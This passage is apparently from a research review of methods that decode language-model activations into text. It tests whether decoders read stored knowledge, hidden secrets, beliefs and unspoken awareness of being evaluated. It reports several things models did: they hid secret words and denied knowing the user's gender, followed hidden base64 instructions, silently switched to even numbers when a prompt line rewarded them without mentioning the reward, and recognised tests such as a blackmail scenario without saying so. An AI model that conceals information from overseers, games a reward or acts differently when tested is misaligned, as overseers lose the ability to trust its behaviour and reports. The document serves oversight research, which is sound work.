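The rule of thumb about repetition may not carry over to claims about deception either. Activations at neighbouring tokens share almost all their context. If something in that context leads the verbalizer to output a false claim that the model is being deceptive, the same claim can recur at ten tokens in a row. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could verify that repeated claims about the text were more likely to be accurate. To do the same for claims about deception, they would need an independent way of knowing when the model was deceptive.

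A good reconstruction score doesn't show that an explanation is accurate. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that an explanation can contain enough information to identify an activation while describing it wrongly. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), explanations from a closely related decoder studied by Chalnev picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7 per cent of the time, yet linear probes classified the same activations better than the decoder did. Chalnev took the retrieval result mainly as confirmation that the training cycle worked, not as evidence that the descriptions were good.

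Later evaluations have begun to separate these measurements. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) scores the predictions someone can make from an explanation without seeing the source text, and separately checks whether the source text supports each claim. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) judges whether each claim is true of the activation, but explicitly does not treat this as a test of whether the claim describes the model's later computation.

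The scores can also move in different directions. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested whether autoencoders could reveal a model's latent knowledge, tell whether a hint had misled it, and detect when it made something up without saying so. Every score improved early in training, but longer training made some of the auditing scores worse. They also developed extensions that reduce false claims. This makes the explanations more trustworthy but does not by itself show where the true claims came from. To test whether a decoder can read a fact from the weights, an experimenter has to control what information the decoder already has, so Li and colleagues went on to invent people that no other model could have learned about.

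## Testing whether a decoder reads knowledge stored in the weights

A model's weights contain everything it has learned, but very little of that affects any one activation. If a model has learned that Maria Silva likes pizza, that fact affects its activations on "My name is Maria Silva" only if a computation in its layers retrieves it. Researchers call this retrieval "recall". Without it, the activations may hold her name and nothing about food, and even a perfect decoder couldn't extract the fact from them. An experimenter therefore needs some evidence that the target model recalled a fact before concluding that the decoder failed to read it.

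### When a stored fact reaches the activations

How a model learned a fact affects when it recalls that fact. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography contained six facts, including a birth date, a university and an employer. They then fine-tuned the models to answer questions about half of the people and tested them on the other half.

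When each person had a single biography, with the facts in the same order for everyone, the model could reproduce the biographies almost perfectly but answered only 9.7 per cent of the test questions correctly. When each person had five biographies, with different wording and the sentences shuffled, it answered 96.6 per cent correctly.

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained probes on the activations at several points in each biography. In the model trained on single biographies, a probe for the employer was right about 2 per cent of the time, close to guessing, until just before the employer's name, when its accuracy rose to nearly 100 per cent. The model had apparently learned to predict the employer from the preceding facts, for example that a person born on 2 October 1996 who studied at MIT works at Meta. In the model trained on varied biographies, the probes identified all six facts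 almost perfectly at the first point tested, after the person's name but before any of the facts.

Both models had the employer in their weights, but only the one trained on varied biographies recalled it from the name. A decoder given the name's activation from the other model would fail even if the decoder itself worked well. These were small models and the probes used their final layer, whereas activation decoders usually take a middle layer of a much larger model, so the figures may not apply there. The results are still a good reason to vary the training text. The experiments with invented people described below used 500 texts about each person, in many styles.

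The prompt also matters. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to hide a secret word, then sent them messages demanding it. Several interpretability methods did poorly on these messages. Cywiński and colleagues suggest this is because a model can refuse without retrieving the word, so a representation of it appears in only a fraction of the replies.

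An experimenter could make recall much more likely by ending the prompt with "Maria Silva's favourite food is". But the model would then be about to write "pizza", and a decoder that returned "pizza" might have picked up the upcoming answer. A prompt with only the name reduces that risk but makes recall less certain.

### Teaching the target model facts that the decoder lacks

In a controlled test, the experimenter trains the target model on texts about invented people and keeps those texts from the decoder. She questions the target to confirm that it has learned the facts. Then she gives it a prompt containing only a name, passes the activations to the decoder and asks the decoder about the person. The decoder can answer correctly only by using the activations or by guessing, so she also has to work out how often guessing would succeed.

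Li and colleagues, in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, built the PersonaQA dataset for this purpose. It covers 72 invented people, each with a country of origin and a favourite food, drink, sport, music genre and board game. They made three versions of the dataset and trained a separate target model on each.

In the original version, the facts fit the names, so Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes biryani and cricket. In the shuffled version, he keeps his name but comes from France and likes Argentine barbecue and skiing. The fantasy version uses invented names and facts, so Gravos Brixuna comes from Veloria and plays zephyrball.

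The researchers gave each target the prompt "My name is" followed by a name, and tested the same two decoders as before, LIT and Patchscopes. They also gave the prompt to a text-only baseline. The table shows how often each method identified the right country when all the models were versions of Llama 3.1 8B.

| Version of PersonaQA | What the name suggests | Text-only baseline | Patchscopes | LIT |
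|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Usually the right country | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.72 |
| Shuffled | Usually a wrong country | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Fantasy | No real country | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

LIT's accuracy fell sharply once the name no longer gave the answer away. Its score on board games was 0.42 in the original version, 0.01 in the shuffled version and 0.00 in the fantasy version. On music, the scores were 0.33, 0.06 and 0.00. With Ministral 8B, it named every country correctly in the original version, 1 per cent in the shuffled version and none in the fantasy version. A researcher who had run only the original version might have concluded that LIT could read a person's country from the target's memory, because its score of 0.72 was twice the baseline's and the difference was statistically significant.

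The fantasy target had learned its facts reasonably well. When Li and colleagues prompted it with the start of a sentence, such as "Gravos Brixuna is from", it produced between 50 and 92 per cent of the correct tokens, depending on the attribute. A Llama model without this training produced none. A failure to learn the facts therefore can't explain the decoders' scores of zero, but the target may not have recalled the facts from the name alone.

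### Keeping the names and swapping the weights

Li and colleagues also scored the decoders' answers against the facts the other target had learned. Comparing these scores with the main results directly tests for stored knowledge, since the names stay the same and only the target's weights change. The table shows LIT's accuracy on countries and then its average over all six attributes, calculated from the published scores.

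| Facts the target had learned | Accuracy against the original facts | Accuracy against the shuffled facts |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.72 (average 0.33) | 0.03 (average 0.04) |
| Shuffled | 0.94 (average 0.40) | 0.03 (average 0.04) |

LIT's answers did not move towards the shuffled facts when the target learned them, although they should have if LIT had access to what the target had learned. LIT gave the shuffled country 3 per cent of the time whichever set of facts the target had learned. With activations from the target that had learned the shuffled countries, it still gave the original ones 94 per cent of the time.

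Li and colleagues conclude that the decoder was relying on its own knowledge of the world. That is the most likely explanation, but the stereotype may instead have come from the target. The target was also a Llama model, and it presumably associated the name Mohammad Aziz with Pakistan before it was taught that he was French. Some of that association may have remained in its activations, and LIT may have decoded it from them. The swap shows that LIT missed what the target had newly learned, but it doesn't show which of the two models supplied the stereotype.

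Patchscopes scored higher, with 0.24 on sports and 0.27 on board games in the shuffled version, but guessing is enough to explain these scores. It had 32 attempts at each question, and the number of popular sports is small. When the researchers gave an ordinary Llama model as many attempts and no activations, it scored 0.19 on both. Patchscopes also did about as well against the shuffled facts (0.22 and 0.27) when its activations came from the target that had never learned them.

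The fantasy version is harder than it looks because the decoder has never encountered "Veloria" and would have to spell out the new name from the activations, whereas it can answer "France" by connecting an activation to a word it already knows. A decoder that fails at this could still report new facts made up of familiar concepts. The shuffled version tests that ability more fairly, which is partly why Karvonen and colleagues later chose it. The fantasy result still matters to an auditor, because a model might learn a project's codename or another term the decoder doesn't know.

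### Giving the decoder facts of its own

Li and colleagues next asked whether a decoder would do better if it shared some of the target's knowledge. They made a larger fantasy dataset with 200 people and at most ten possible answers for each attribute. The target learned about all 200 people. The decoders learned about 160 of them, and Li and colleagues tested the decoders on the other 40. For comparison, they trained a probe for each attribute on the target's activations for the same 160 people.

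Scores on all six attributes were now above zero, ranging from 0.15 to 0.33 for LIT, 0.18 to 0.47 for Patchscopes and 0.18 to 0.38 for the probes. Li and colleagues take this to mean that a decoder may need training on the same kind of data as the model it inspects. That would make decoders much less useful for finding out what a model knows.

However, the decoders had learned the list of possible answers, though nothing about the 40 test people, and this is a simpler explanation for the improvement. Choosing at random from ten answers is right 10 per cent of the time, and from a shorter list more often. LIT averaged 0.24 over the six attributes, so it may have extracted something from the activations, but much of its rise from zero could have come from learning the list. With 40 test people, each person also accounts for 2.5 percentage points.

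The probes averaged 0.25, about the same as LIT. A probe starts with no information about fantasy foods, so any accuracy beyond guessing must come from the activations. But these probes are a poor guide to how much the activations contained. The researchers fitted each probe to data from 160 people, using vectors of 4,096 numbers, and ran the fitting procedure for only five iterations. When prompted directly, the target produced 91 per cent of the correct tokens for food, while the food probe scored 0.38. The name alone may not have been enough for the target's activations to encode the food, or the probe may have failed to detect it. For countries, the target produced only 20 per cent of the correct tokens when prompted directly, so neither a probe nor a decoder could be expected to do well.

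The researchers then reversed the arrangement, using an ordinary Llama model with no knowledge of the fantasy people as the target and a decoder trained on facts about them. A faithful decoder should have found nothing to report, but LIT scored between 0.12 and 0.45, and Patchscopes between 0.24 and 0.50. LIT's average was 0.27, slightly higher than when the target had been trained on the facts.

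Some of this is also guessing from a short list, but guessing is unlikely to explain LIT's score of 0.45 on favourite foods. The decoder had already learned the foods before it was trained on activations, producing 93 per cent of the correct tokens. It most likely recovered the name from the activations and looked up the food in its own weights. An auditor would have seen a correct, specific answer about a fact that the target model had never learned.

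### Activation oracles on shuffled facts

Karvonen and colleagues tested oracles on questions about invented people, including Maria Silva, using their own shuffled dataset. The oracles had not been trained on the biographies. On the open models they tested (Qwen3-8B, Gemma-2-9B-IT and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct), untrained decoders answered about 5 per cent of the questions correctly, and oracles trained on the full training set answered about 14 per cent correctly. On Claude Haiku 3.5, a closed model from Anthropic, the figure was 35 per cent.

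Five per cent is about what guessing would achieve. Often only three to five of the 100 people share a particular food or game, so a decoder that always gave one of these answers would be right 3 to 5 per cent of the time. The difference between 5 and 14 per cent is harder to interpret. The oracles may have read some of the facts, but they may also have learned to give short, plausible answers, which would make them better guessers than an untrained model.

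A stricter comparison would give the same oracle the same names, but with activations from the original model, which never learned the biographies. If the oracle scored 5 per cent on those activations and 14 per cent on the fine-tuned model's, the extra nine points would have come from the change in the weights. If it scored 14 per cent on both, all of its correct answers could have been guesses.

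The gains on Qwen3-8B came mostly from broader training. An oracle trained only on Pan and colleagues' questions about system prompts did poorly. Adding the classification and text-prediction tasks improved it greatly, with text prediction helping most. This may help explain why LIT, which was trained only on the system-prompt questions, failed. It also raises the possibility that the oracle reached the fact indirectly. Karvonen and colleagues trained the target to follow each name with a biography, and half of the text-prediction examples train the oracle to predict what comes next. An oracle could therefore use the activation at "Silva" to predict "pizza" as a likely upcoming word.

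Adding more kinds of training data made no clear difference on Haiku, so the explanation for Qwen doesn't account for Haiku's higher score. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that Haiku may have learned the facts differently, or that differences in how they trained the oracles may have mattered. For example, they updated all of the Haiku oracles' weights and used activations from only one layer. For the open models' oracles, they trained a small set of added weights and used activations from three layers.

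They also caution that nobody knows the highest score a decoder could achieve here. There were too few people with each attribute to train a probe, and the probes in Li and colleagues' related experiment averaged only about 25 per cent. The targets' own knowledge was uneven. They answered open questions such as "What is Maria Silva's favorite sport?" correctly more than 80 per cent of the time. On yes-or-no questions, such as whether her favourite sport was hockey, they were right about 55 per cent of the time, and random answers would score 50.

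A fact that a model can produce only in response to certain wordings may be hard to detect in its activations when the prompt contains just a name. Yet on yes/no questions, the Llama and Qwen oracles did better than the targets whose activations they received. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the oracles may reach information that the targets can't easily use to answer yes/no questions. If so, a decoder could reveal information that direct questioning misses, even when the target isn't hiding anything.

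### Secrets in the weights and secrets in the prompt

The activation oracles' best results on stored knowledge come from models trained to keep secrets. Cywiński and colleagues built three kinds of these models, and the secret comes from the weights in only two of them.

One kind of model gives hints about a secret word, as players do in the game Taboo. For each word, the developers fine-tuned a copy of Gemma 2 9B on 300 conversations in which a user guesses and the model gives hints. The secret word never appears in these conversations, so the model has to infer it from the hints it learns to give. An earlier paper, *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), describes 20 such models, whose words were drawn from a list of 1,000 common English nouns. Its simulated users never guess the right word, which keeps the word out of the training text.

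Another kind of model has learned the user's gender. Cywiński and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of Gemma on answers suited to a woman and another on answers suited to a man, using 500 questions on subjects such as health and lifestyle. Both copies also learned to deny knowing the user's gender.

The third kind, a version of Llama 3.3 70B, follows hidden base64 instructions, such as one to reply in Polish. Cywiński and colleagues call these instructions secret side constraints.

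The researchers checked that each model used its secret. They asked the Taboo models to give hints about any word, asked the gender models questions whose correct answer depended on the user's gender, and gave the side-constraint model new instructions. In each case, the fine-tuned model did about as well as an ordinary model that had the secret in its prompt.

Karvonen and colleagues then tried their oracles on these models, using prompts that asked for the secret without containing it in readable form. For the Taboo models, one prompt was "This is a demand, not a request. What is the word?" The oracle named the secret word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. On the side constraint, the oracle scored 59 per cent, compared with 52 per cent for the best earlier method. It identified the user's gender 97 per cent of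 the time.

A simple bound helps to interpret the Taboo result. All 20 models received the same prompts, so a decoder whose answers didn't depend on the weights would give each word $w$ with the same probability $q(w)$ for every model. If it names one word at a time, its average accuracy over the 20 secret words can be no higher than

$$\frac{1}{20}\sum_{k=1}^{20} q(w_k) \le \frac{1}{20} = 5\%$$

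because the probabilities of different words cannot add up to more than 1. The oracle's 21 per cent is four times this limit, so at least some of its answers must have depended on the target's weights. The same reasoning gives a limit of 50 per cent for gender. There is no such limit for the side constraint, because the instruction changes with the prompt.

| Secret | Where the target gets it | Oracle's score | Limit for a decoder unaffected by the weights |
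|---|---|---|---|
| Taboo word | Fine-tuning | 21% | 5% |
| User's gender | Fine-tuning | 97% | 50% |
| Side constraint | The prompt, in base64 | 59% | None |

The side-constraint score is therefore evidence about prompt content, although the oracle may have used the target's own decoding of the base64. Cywiński and colleagues found some sign of such decoding in a copy of Llama without the secret-keeping training. Its activations still gave a small clue to the hidden instruction, because the model could already decode some base64. In the Taboo and gender settings, activations from ordinary models gave no useful clue.

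The comparison between 21 and 4 per cent roughly measures how much better the oracle is. Karvonen and colleagues took the 4 per cent from Cywiński and colleagues, who averaged over three secret words and had a small language model guess each word from the output of the interpretability tools. The oracle was tested on 20 words and answered directly. The bound doesn't depend on that comparison, so it is better evidence that the oracle used the weights.

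A model that has learned to refuse when asked for its secret word has little need to recall it, which may explain why the Taboo score isn't higher. Karvonen and colleagues got better results when they gave the oracle a single activation from the marker that opens the assistant's turn, instead of activations from the whole prompt. The model begins to prepare its reply at that marker, so the word may be easiest to find there.

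Gender was probably much easier to decode, because there are only two answers and one of the oracle's training datasets contains 48,000 examples of questions about gender, such as whether a text concerns a man. Even so, the result depended on how the researchers trained the oracle. Trained only on system-prompt questions, it scored 91 per cent with the best of six learning rates (the size of each training step) and 65 per cent with the next best. An auditor who had chosen a poorer learning rate might have concluded that the target held no clear information about gender.

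Fine-tuning a model on one narrow subject can also make that subject unusually easy to detect in its activations. Cywiński and colleagues saw this in an earlier draft, where methods that used the model's internals did unrealistically well on Taboo. They retrained the Taboo and gender models with ten times as much unrelated conversation mixed in. This reduces the problem, but a fact learned in a single late round of training may still be easier to detect than one learned from scattered web pages.

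The secret-keeping models also have far less to recall than Karvonen and colleagues' PersonaQA targets. A gender model learns one fact and uses it in many of its answers. Each PersonaQA target learned 600 facts, six for each of 100 people, and each fact matters only when a particular name comes up. Oracles can evidently detect a single fact that fine-tuning has made central to a model's behaviour, but the evidence that they can pick out one fact among hundreds is much weaker. The fantasy results also suggest that LIT and Patchscopes cannot report a concept they have never learned.

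### Facts that the decoder and target both know

All these experiments depend on knowing exactly what the target learned and what the decoder did not. Auditors of a real model usually know neither. They want to find out about things the model learned in its main training, and a decoder that started as a copy of the model will have learned nearly all of them too.

Jakkli and colleagues met this problem on topics that Chinese models censor, where their oracle sometimes revealed more without activations than with them. In those cases, the oracle's own weights and the question were enough to produce the answer. A model that avoids a subject may still have a good deal of information about it stored in its weights, but an oracle that describes the suppressed facts does not necessarily get them from the model's activations.

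One possible explanation is that training the oracle to answer questions weakened its tendency to censor. The oracle starts with both the target's knowledge and its tendency to withhold it, and then training rewards direct answers. If the tendency fades faster than the knowledge, the oracle will produce information that the target withholds, regardless of which activations it receives.

A correct account of a censored event from the oracle would still suggest that the original model had learned the details, because the oracle's training on activations is unlikely to have taught them. This inference relies on the oracle and the target having a common origin, and it fails if someone has since fine-tuned the target to add or remove those facts. A correct account also doesn't show that the target recalled the event while processing the prompt. An auditor could get the same kind of evidence without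 decoding activations, by fine-tuning a copy of the target to answer questions directly and then asking it about the event.

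## Testing whether the model takes the decoded information to be true

A model's activations can contain information that the model does not accept. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a test in which a user gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem and asked it to use a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the testers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then used an attribution graph, which estimates how much each internal feature contributes to an output. In the graph, a feature for numbers ending in 91, which the model had computed before it called the tool, outweighed a feature for numbers ending in 92. A decoder that returned "492" would have recovered a number that the model represented but rejected.

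A model can represent a claim without believing it, for example when it quotes somebody, plays a character or prepares a rebuttal. If a prompt reads "Maria's brother wrongly insists that she loves pizza", a decoder that recovers everything except "wrongly" will report a belief that the model may not hold.

### What would count as a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four standards for calling an internal representation belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

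Accuracy means that, on subjects the model should know about, most of the claims the representation marks as true are true. A model can have some false beliefs, but mostly false beliefs could not explain why it performs well. Accuracy alone is a weak test because other properties, such as being easy to verify online, correlate with truth in any set of uncontroversial facts. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein took probes that other researchers had trained on statements like "Paris is the capital of France" and tested them on negated statements. The probes' accuracy fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent.

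Coherence would have exposed that failure, since it requires a decoder to give the same answer for two wordings of one claim and opposite answers for a claim and its negation. But a decoder that tracks whether most Westerners believe a claim can be about as coherent as one that tracks whether the claim is true. Uniformity requires the same decoder to work across subjects, from cities to arithmetic. Herrmann and Levinstein call this a pragmatic requirement because it mainly helps the people using the decoder.

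The use criterion requires that the representation help determine what the model writes. In their example, a model recommends an umbrella for a walk in the rain. An experimenter then shifts the model's activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity, and the model recommends a newspaper instead. A change like this would be evidence that the model had been relying on the claim.

An auditor who has decoded a single claim, such as "Maria likes pizza", can turn these standards into tests of the target model. She can ask the model whether the claim is true, then reword and negate the question to see whether the answers stay consistent. She can also ask a question that depends on the claim only indirectly, such as how much Maria spends at Italian restaurants, or have the model order dinner for Maria. Finally, she can challenge the claim and see whether the model abandons it.

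The last test needs care because Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether belief requires stability over time, and a model should revise its claim if Maria writes that she no longer likes pizza. Giving up the claim because someone asks "Are you sure?" is a stronger sign that the model didn't take it to be true, since the question provides no evidence about Maria.

### Facts in the prompt and facts in the weights

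Slocum, Minder and colleagues (*Believe It or Not*, 2025) ran tests of this kind on 24 false facts, including the claim that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They implanted the facts in Llama 3.3 70B one at a time. For some tests they used a persuasive system prompt, and for others they fine-tuned the model on 40,000 synthetic documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, written as if the fact were true. A third method, which edits particular weights directly, did poorly throughout.

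Both the prompted and the fine-tuned models used most of the facts in practical tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven, and in indirect estimates, such as a bakery's maintenance budget. Slocum and colleagues challenged each model by telling it that it had learned something false and should answer from common sense, and by having a second model argue against the fact over four turns. The prompted models often gave up the fact, whereas the fine-tuned models mostly kept it unless it contradicted basic world knowledge. One model that had learned that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

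A model can therefore reason from a claim and act on it without firmly believing it, and its activations may not reveal how strong the belief is either. Slocum and colleagues trained a probe on 200 true and false statements of general knowledge, then applied it to the implanted facts. In both the prompted and the fine-tuned models, the probe classified the false version of most facts as true and the correct version as false. This matched how the prompted models behaved before anyone challenged them. An activation oracle trained on similar labels to answer "Is this statement true?" could give the same misleading answer.

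A stricter probe, trained on a smaller model, distinguished most of the implanted falsehoods from true statements and failed only on the most plausible ones. But Slocum and colleagues caution that a difference in the activations doesn't imply that the model disbelieves the falsehoods. Their synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text, and the probe may have picked up traces of this difference in wording.

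Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to make a model treat a fact in its prompt like one it had learned in training. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on documents about many false facts, putting the relevant fact inside a tag before each document. They then put new false facts in the tag, for example that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas. The original model sometimes went along with a fact, but it almost always named the prompt as the source. It asserted the fact as its own knowledge in 9 per cent of answers to simple questions. After training on 10,000 facts, it did so in 86 per cent.

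Since a model could learn to stop citing the prompt without believing the fact, Sutradhar and Roger also looked at the activations. They used a Jacobian lens, which estimates the words that a middle-layer activation makes more likely in the model's output, and counted words such as "false" and "wrong". The original model's count was well above normal when the tag held a false fact, while the fine-tuned model's count was about the same for false facts as for true ones, which suggests that it no longer registered the false facts as false. However, the fine-tuned model's count was also lower than the original's for false statements outside the tag, so the training may have weakened its response to falsehoods in general. The fine-tuned model was also easier to talk out of a fact than models trained on documents about that fact alone.

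These two models would make a good test for a decoder. Both can receive the same sentence about New York, which the original model appears to represent as false and the fine-tuned model does not. If a decoder returns "New York City is the capital of Canada" for both, it has recovered prompt content. Its output would have to differ between the two models to show that it reads belief.

What a model represents as true can also change during a conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B to tell factual from non-factual answers to yes/no questions. They summarised its readings with a margin:

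$$\text{margin} = \sum_i \left[\phi(q_i, a_i^+) - \phi(q_i, a_i^-)\right]$$

Here $\phi$ is the probe's score, $q_i$ is a question, $a_i^+$ is its factual answer and $a_i^-$ is the opposite answer. The margin is positive when the factual answers score higher overall and negative when the opposite answers do.

Lampinen and colleagues then replayed a conversation in which a model discusses its own consciousness. The margin stayed positive for general questions, such as whether sound travels through a vacuum, but turned negative for questions about the conversation's subject, such as "Do you experience qualia?" People may dispute the factual answer to that question, but the same reversal occurred in a conversation about chakras, in which the model ends up describing itself as a god. Gemma had not written either conversation, so having the text in its context was enough to reverse the margin.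 A science-fiction story presented as a story had a much weaker effect.

The probe might have tracked the answer the model was expected to give instead of the true one. To guard against this, Lampinen and colleagues had trained it partly on examples from a game in which the model gives the opposite of every correct answer, but the margin still reversed. They suggest that the model was playing a role set by the conversation. If so, the probe may be detecting what is true for the character. An auditor who decodes a surprising belief late in a long conversation should therefore check whether it also appears in a new conversation.

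### Beliefs that a model infers from the prompt

Auditors often want to know what a model believes about the current conversation, such as who the user is or whether the exchange is a test. The prompt may not state this information, and the weights cannot contain it because the model was not trained on this conversation. The model has to infer it from the prompt, using what it learned in training. For example, it might infer from the word "vodka" that a user is Russian.

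Such a belief falls between prompt content and stored knowledge, because replacing the word "vodka" in the prompt can change it, and so can retraining the model to associate vodka with Poland. A decoder that recovered the word could also draw the conclusion on its own.

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues decoded the model's activations on one conversation with a Russian reply, the explanations suggested that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker, even before the user mentioned vodka. The model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They also examined five conversations that had ended in Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. In each, the explanations mentioned the language of the reply well before it began and hardly ever mentioned other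 foreign languages.

This led them to suspect a fault in the training data, and they found that some examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply still in the original language. A model trained on these examples could learn to guess a user's "real" language from faint clues.

The discovery supports the explanation of the behaviour, but it doesn't establish that the model had a belief about the user. The faulty examples could also have taught it to prepare a Russian reply without representing anything about the user's background, and a count of the word "Russian" would look much the same in either case. All five conversations ended in a language switch, so the count doesn't show how often the explanations mention a foreign language when no switch follows. The verbalizer may also have learned the same habit, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues typically build their verbalizers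 from early versions of Claude models. To test for a belief, they could have asked the model in English to recommend a helpline or a local newspaper, and checked whether it chose Russian ones.

A second case tested the effect of a belief on action more directly. The system prompt contained a line of code that gave a reward of 0.2 for even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd number. Opus 4.6 always gave an odd number without the code, but with it almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. The explanations stated that even numbers earned a reward, but a decoder could have recovered that from the system prompt.

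Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore edited the explanations. They took the explanation at the end of the line of code, changed "reward" to "penalty", and had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations. The difference between the two gave them a direction for steering, which they averaged over five explanations:

$$v \propto \sum_{k=1}^{5} \left[AR(z_k^{\text{edited}}) - AR(z_k)\right]$$

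Here $z_k$ is an explanation and $AR$ is the reconstructor. Adding $v$ to the activation at that one token made the model give odd numbers much more often, and more often than adding a random vector did. The model always answered with a number. The edit did not mention odd numbers, so the vector probably did not work by directly making the answer's own words more likely. This is good evidence that the model used something like the decoded claim to choose its answer.

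Another possible explanation is that the vector made the model more cautious or obedient. The user had asked for an odd number, so either change would have had the same effect, and a vector derived from the word "penalty" might well cause one. A random vector does not control for this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could have had the user ask for any number, odd or even. If the edited belief still led to odd numbers, obedience would not explain the result.

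The behaviour itself also changed with the size of the reward and with small details of the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that they apparently could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

### Whether the model thinks it is in a test

Safety tests are less informative if a model recognises them and behaves differently. Researchers usually check for this by searching the model's written reasoning for remarks about being in a test, but a model may recognise a test without remarking on it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple et al., 2026) cites figures from the UK AI Security Institute for two successive models. Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned being in a test 11.0 per cent of the time, and Opus 4.6 only 2.3 per cent. But when the institute asked the models afterwards, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5 per cent of tests and Opus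 4.6 identified 45.5 per cent.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their autoencoder to look for this unspoken awareness in Opus 4.6. They picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript, excluding tool calls, and decoded the activation at each into an explanation. A language model graded whether each explanation referred to a test or benchmark. They counted Opus as aware in a transcript if at least one of the 50 explanations referred to one. Two of the researchers graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the language model's grades on 97 per cent of them.

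Nobody can observe the model's actual belief, so they made three changes that should strengthen or weaken it and checked whether the results changed as expected.

| Change | Share of transcripts counted as aware |
|---|---|
| Evaluations instead of real use | Above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations; 4% on transcripts of coding work |
| Rewriting prompts to look more realistic | Equal or lower on all 11 evaluations, though several differences were within noise |
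| Steering towards or away from awareness | Higher or lower, as predicted, on all six evaluations |

On seven of the ten evaluations above 5 per cent, the model never mentioned being in a test, so the explanations contained a signal that its written output did not. The 4 per cent comes from two coding transcripts out of 50, both about designing evaluations, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat it as a rough noise floor. With so few transcripts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 14 per cent, so a result just above 5 per cent is hard to distinguish from noise.

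In a test that gives the model an opportunity to blackmail an engineer, the model wrote that it suspected a test in more transcripts than the autoencoder flagged. The responses ran to thousands of tokens, so a sample of 50 tokens could easily miss the relevant sentence. But sampling was not the only problem, because even the explanations at tokens next to the model's remarks did not mention a test.

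### Why moving in the right direction is not calibration

A calibrated measure would match the model's degree of belief. The three changes test only whether the measure rises and falls with that belief. If the share of aware transcripts goes from 4 to 20 per cent, the model's confidence that it is in a test might have gone from 50 to 60 per cent, or from 5 to 90. The measure would have moved in the right direction in both cases.

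The number also depends on how many tokens the researchers decode. If each explanation had the same independent chance $p$ of mentioning a test, the chance that at least one of $n$ would do so is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If $p$ is 0.1 per cent, decoding 50 tokens per transcript would flag about 5 per cent of transcripts, and decoding 200 would flag about 18 per cent, even if the model's beliefs were the same. Explanations from the same transcript aren't independent, so the real figures would differ, but decoding more tokens can only flag more transcripts.

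Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only to compare evaluations or conditions. Comparing two versions of one evaluation seems safer than comparing different evaluations, because the blackmail test shows that the method can miss much more in some settings than in others.

### Whether recognising test-like text would be enough

A decoder could produce all three results in the table by recognising text that looks like a test, even if the target model had drawn no conclusion about its situation. Benchmark questions differ in wording and layout from ordinary requests, and rewriting them to look realistic removes some of those differences. Steering has the same problem, because the vector came from matched prompts with and without a statement that the model was being tested. Like the pirate vector, it may resemble familiar prompt content.

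The grader made this more likely to matter because it counted an explanation that mentioned a "GPQA-style question" (GPQA is a benchmark of difficult science questions) as a sign of awareness. But a student might paste in such a question for help with revision, and a model could recognise the style without concluding that anyone was testing it.

For one difficult comparison, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues decoded real conversations that Anthropic's systems had flagged for harmful requests or attempts to get round the model's safeguards, which can look like safety tests. The rate of apparent awareness of being tested stayed low, so the decoder wasn't simply responding to harmful content.

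Much of a probe's score can come from the appearance of the prompt. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) found that surface features largely predict which prompts in the usual datasets are evaluations. A direction built to carry no information about evaluation still recovered much of each published probe's score. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) therefore built its probe from 16 pairs of prompts matched in style, length and topic. The prompts in each pair still differed in wording, such as an explicit reference to a benchmark, so a probe could learn to recognise the reference.

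*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) varies a prompt's source and format independently, presenting prompts from both evaluations and ordinary use in a rigid benchmark format and a casual one. A decoder that only recognises test-like text would flag a real user's multiple-choice question and miss a casually worded evaluation. But the target model might make the same mistakes if it also relies on format to decide whether it is being tested. An experimenter would then need to know which prompts the model took for tests.

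### A model that marks the prompts it takes for tests

Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to provide that label. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 synthetic documents describing a fictional family of models that add the symbol § to an answer whenever they believe they are in an evaluation. Further training discouraged the model from discussing evaluations or the symbol in its reasoning. They then used a system prompt to tell the model that it belonged to this family.

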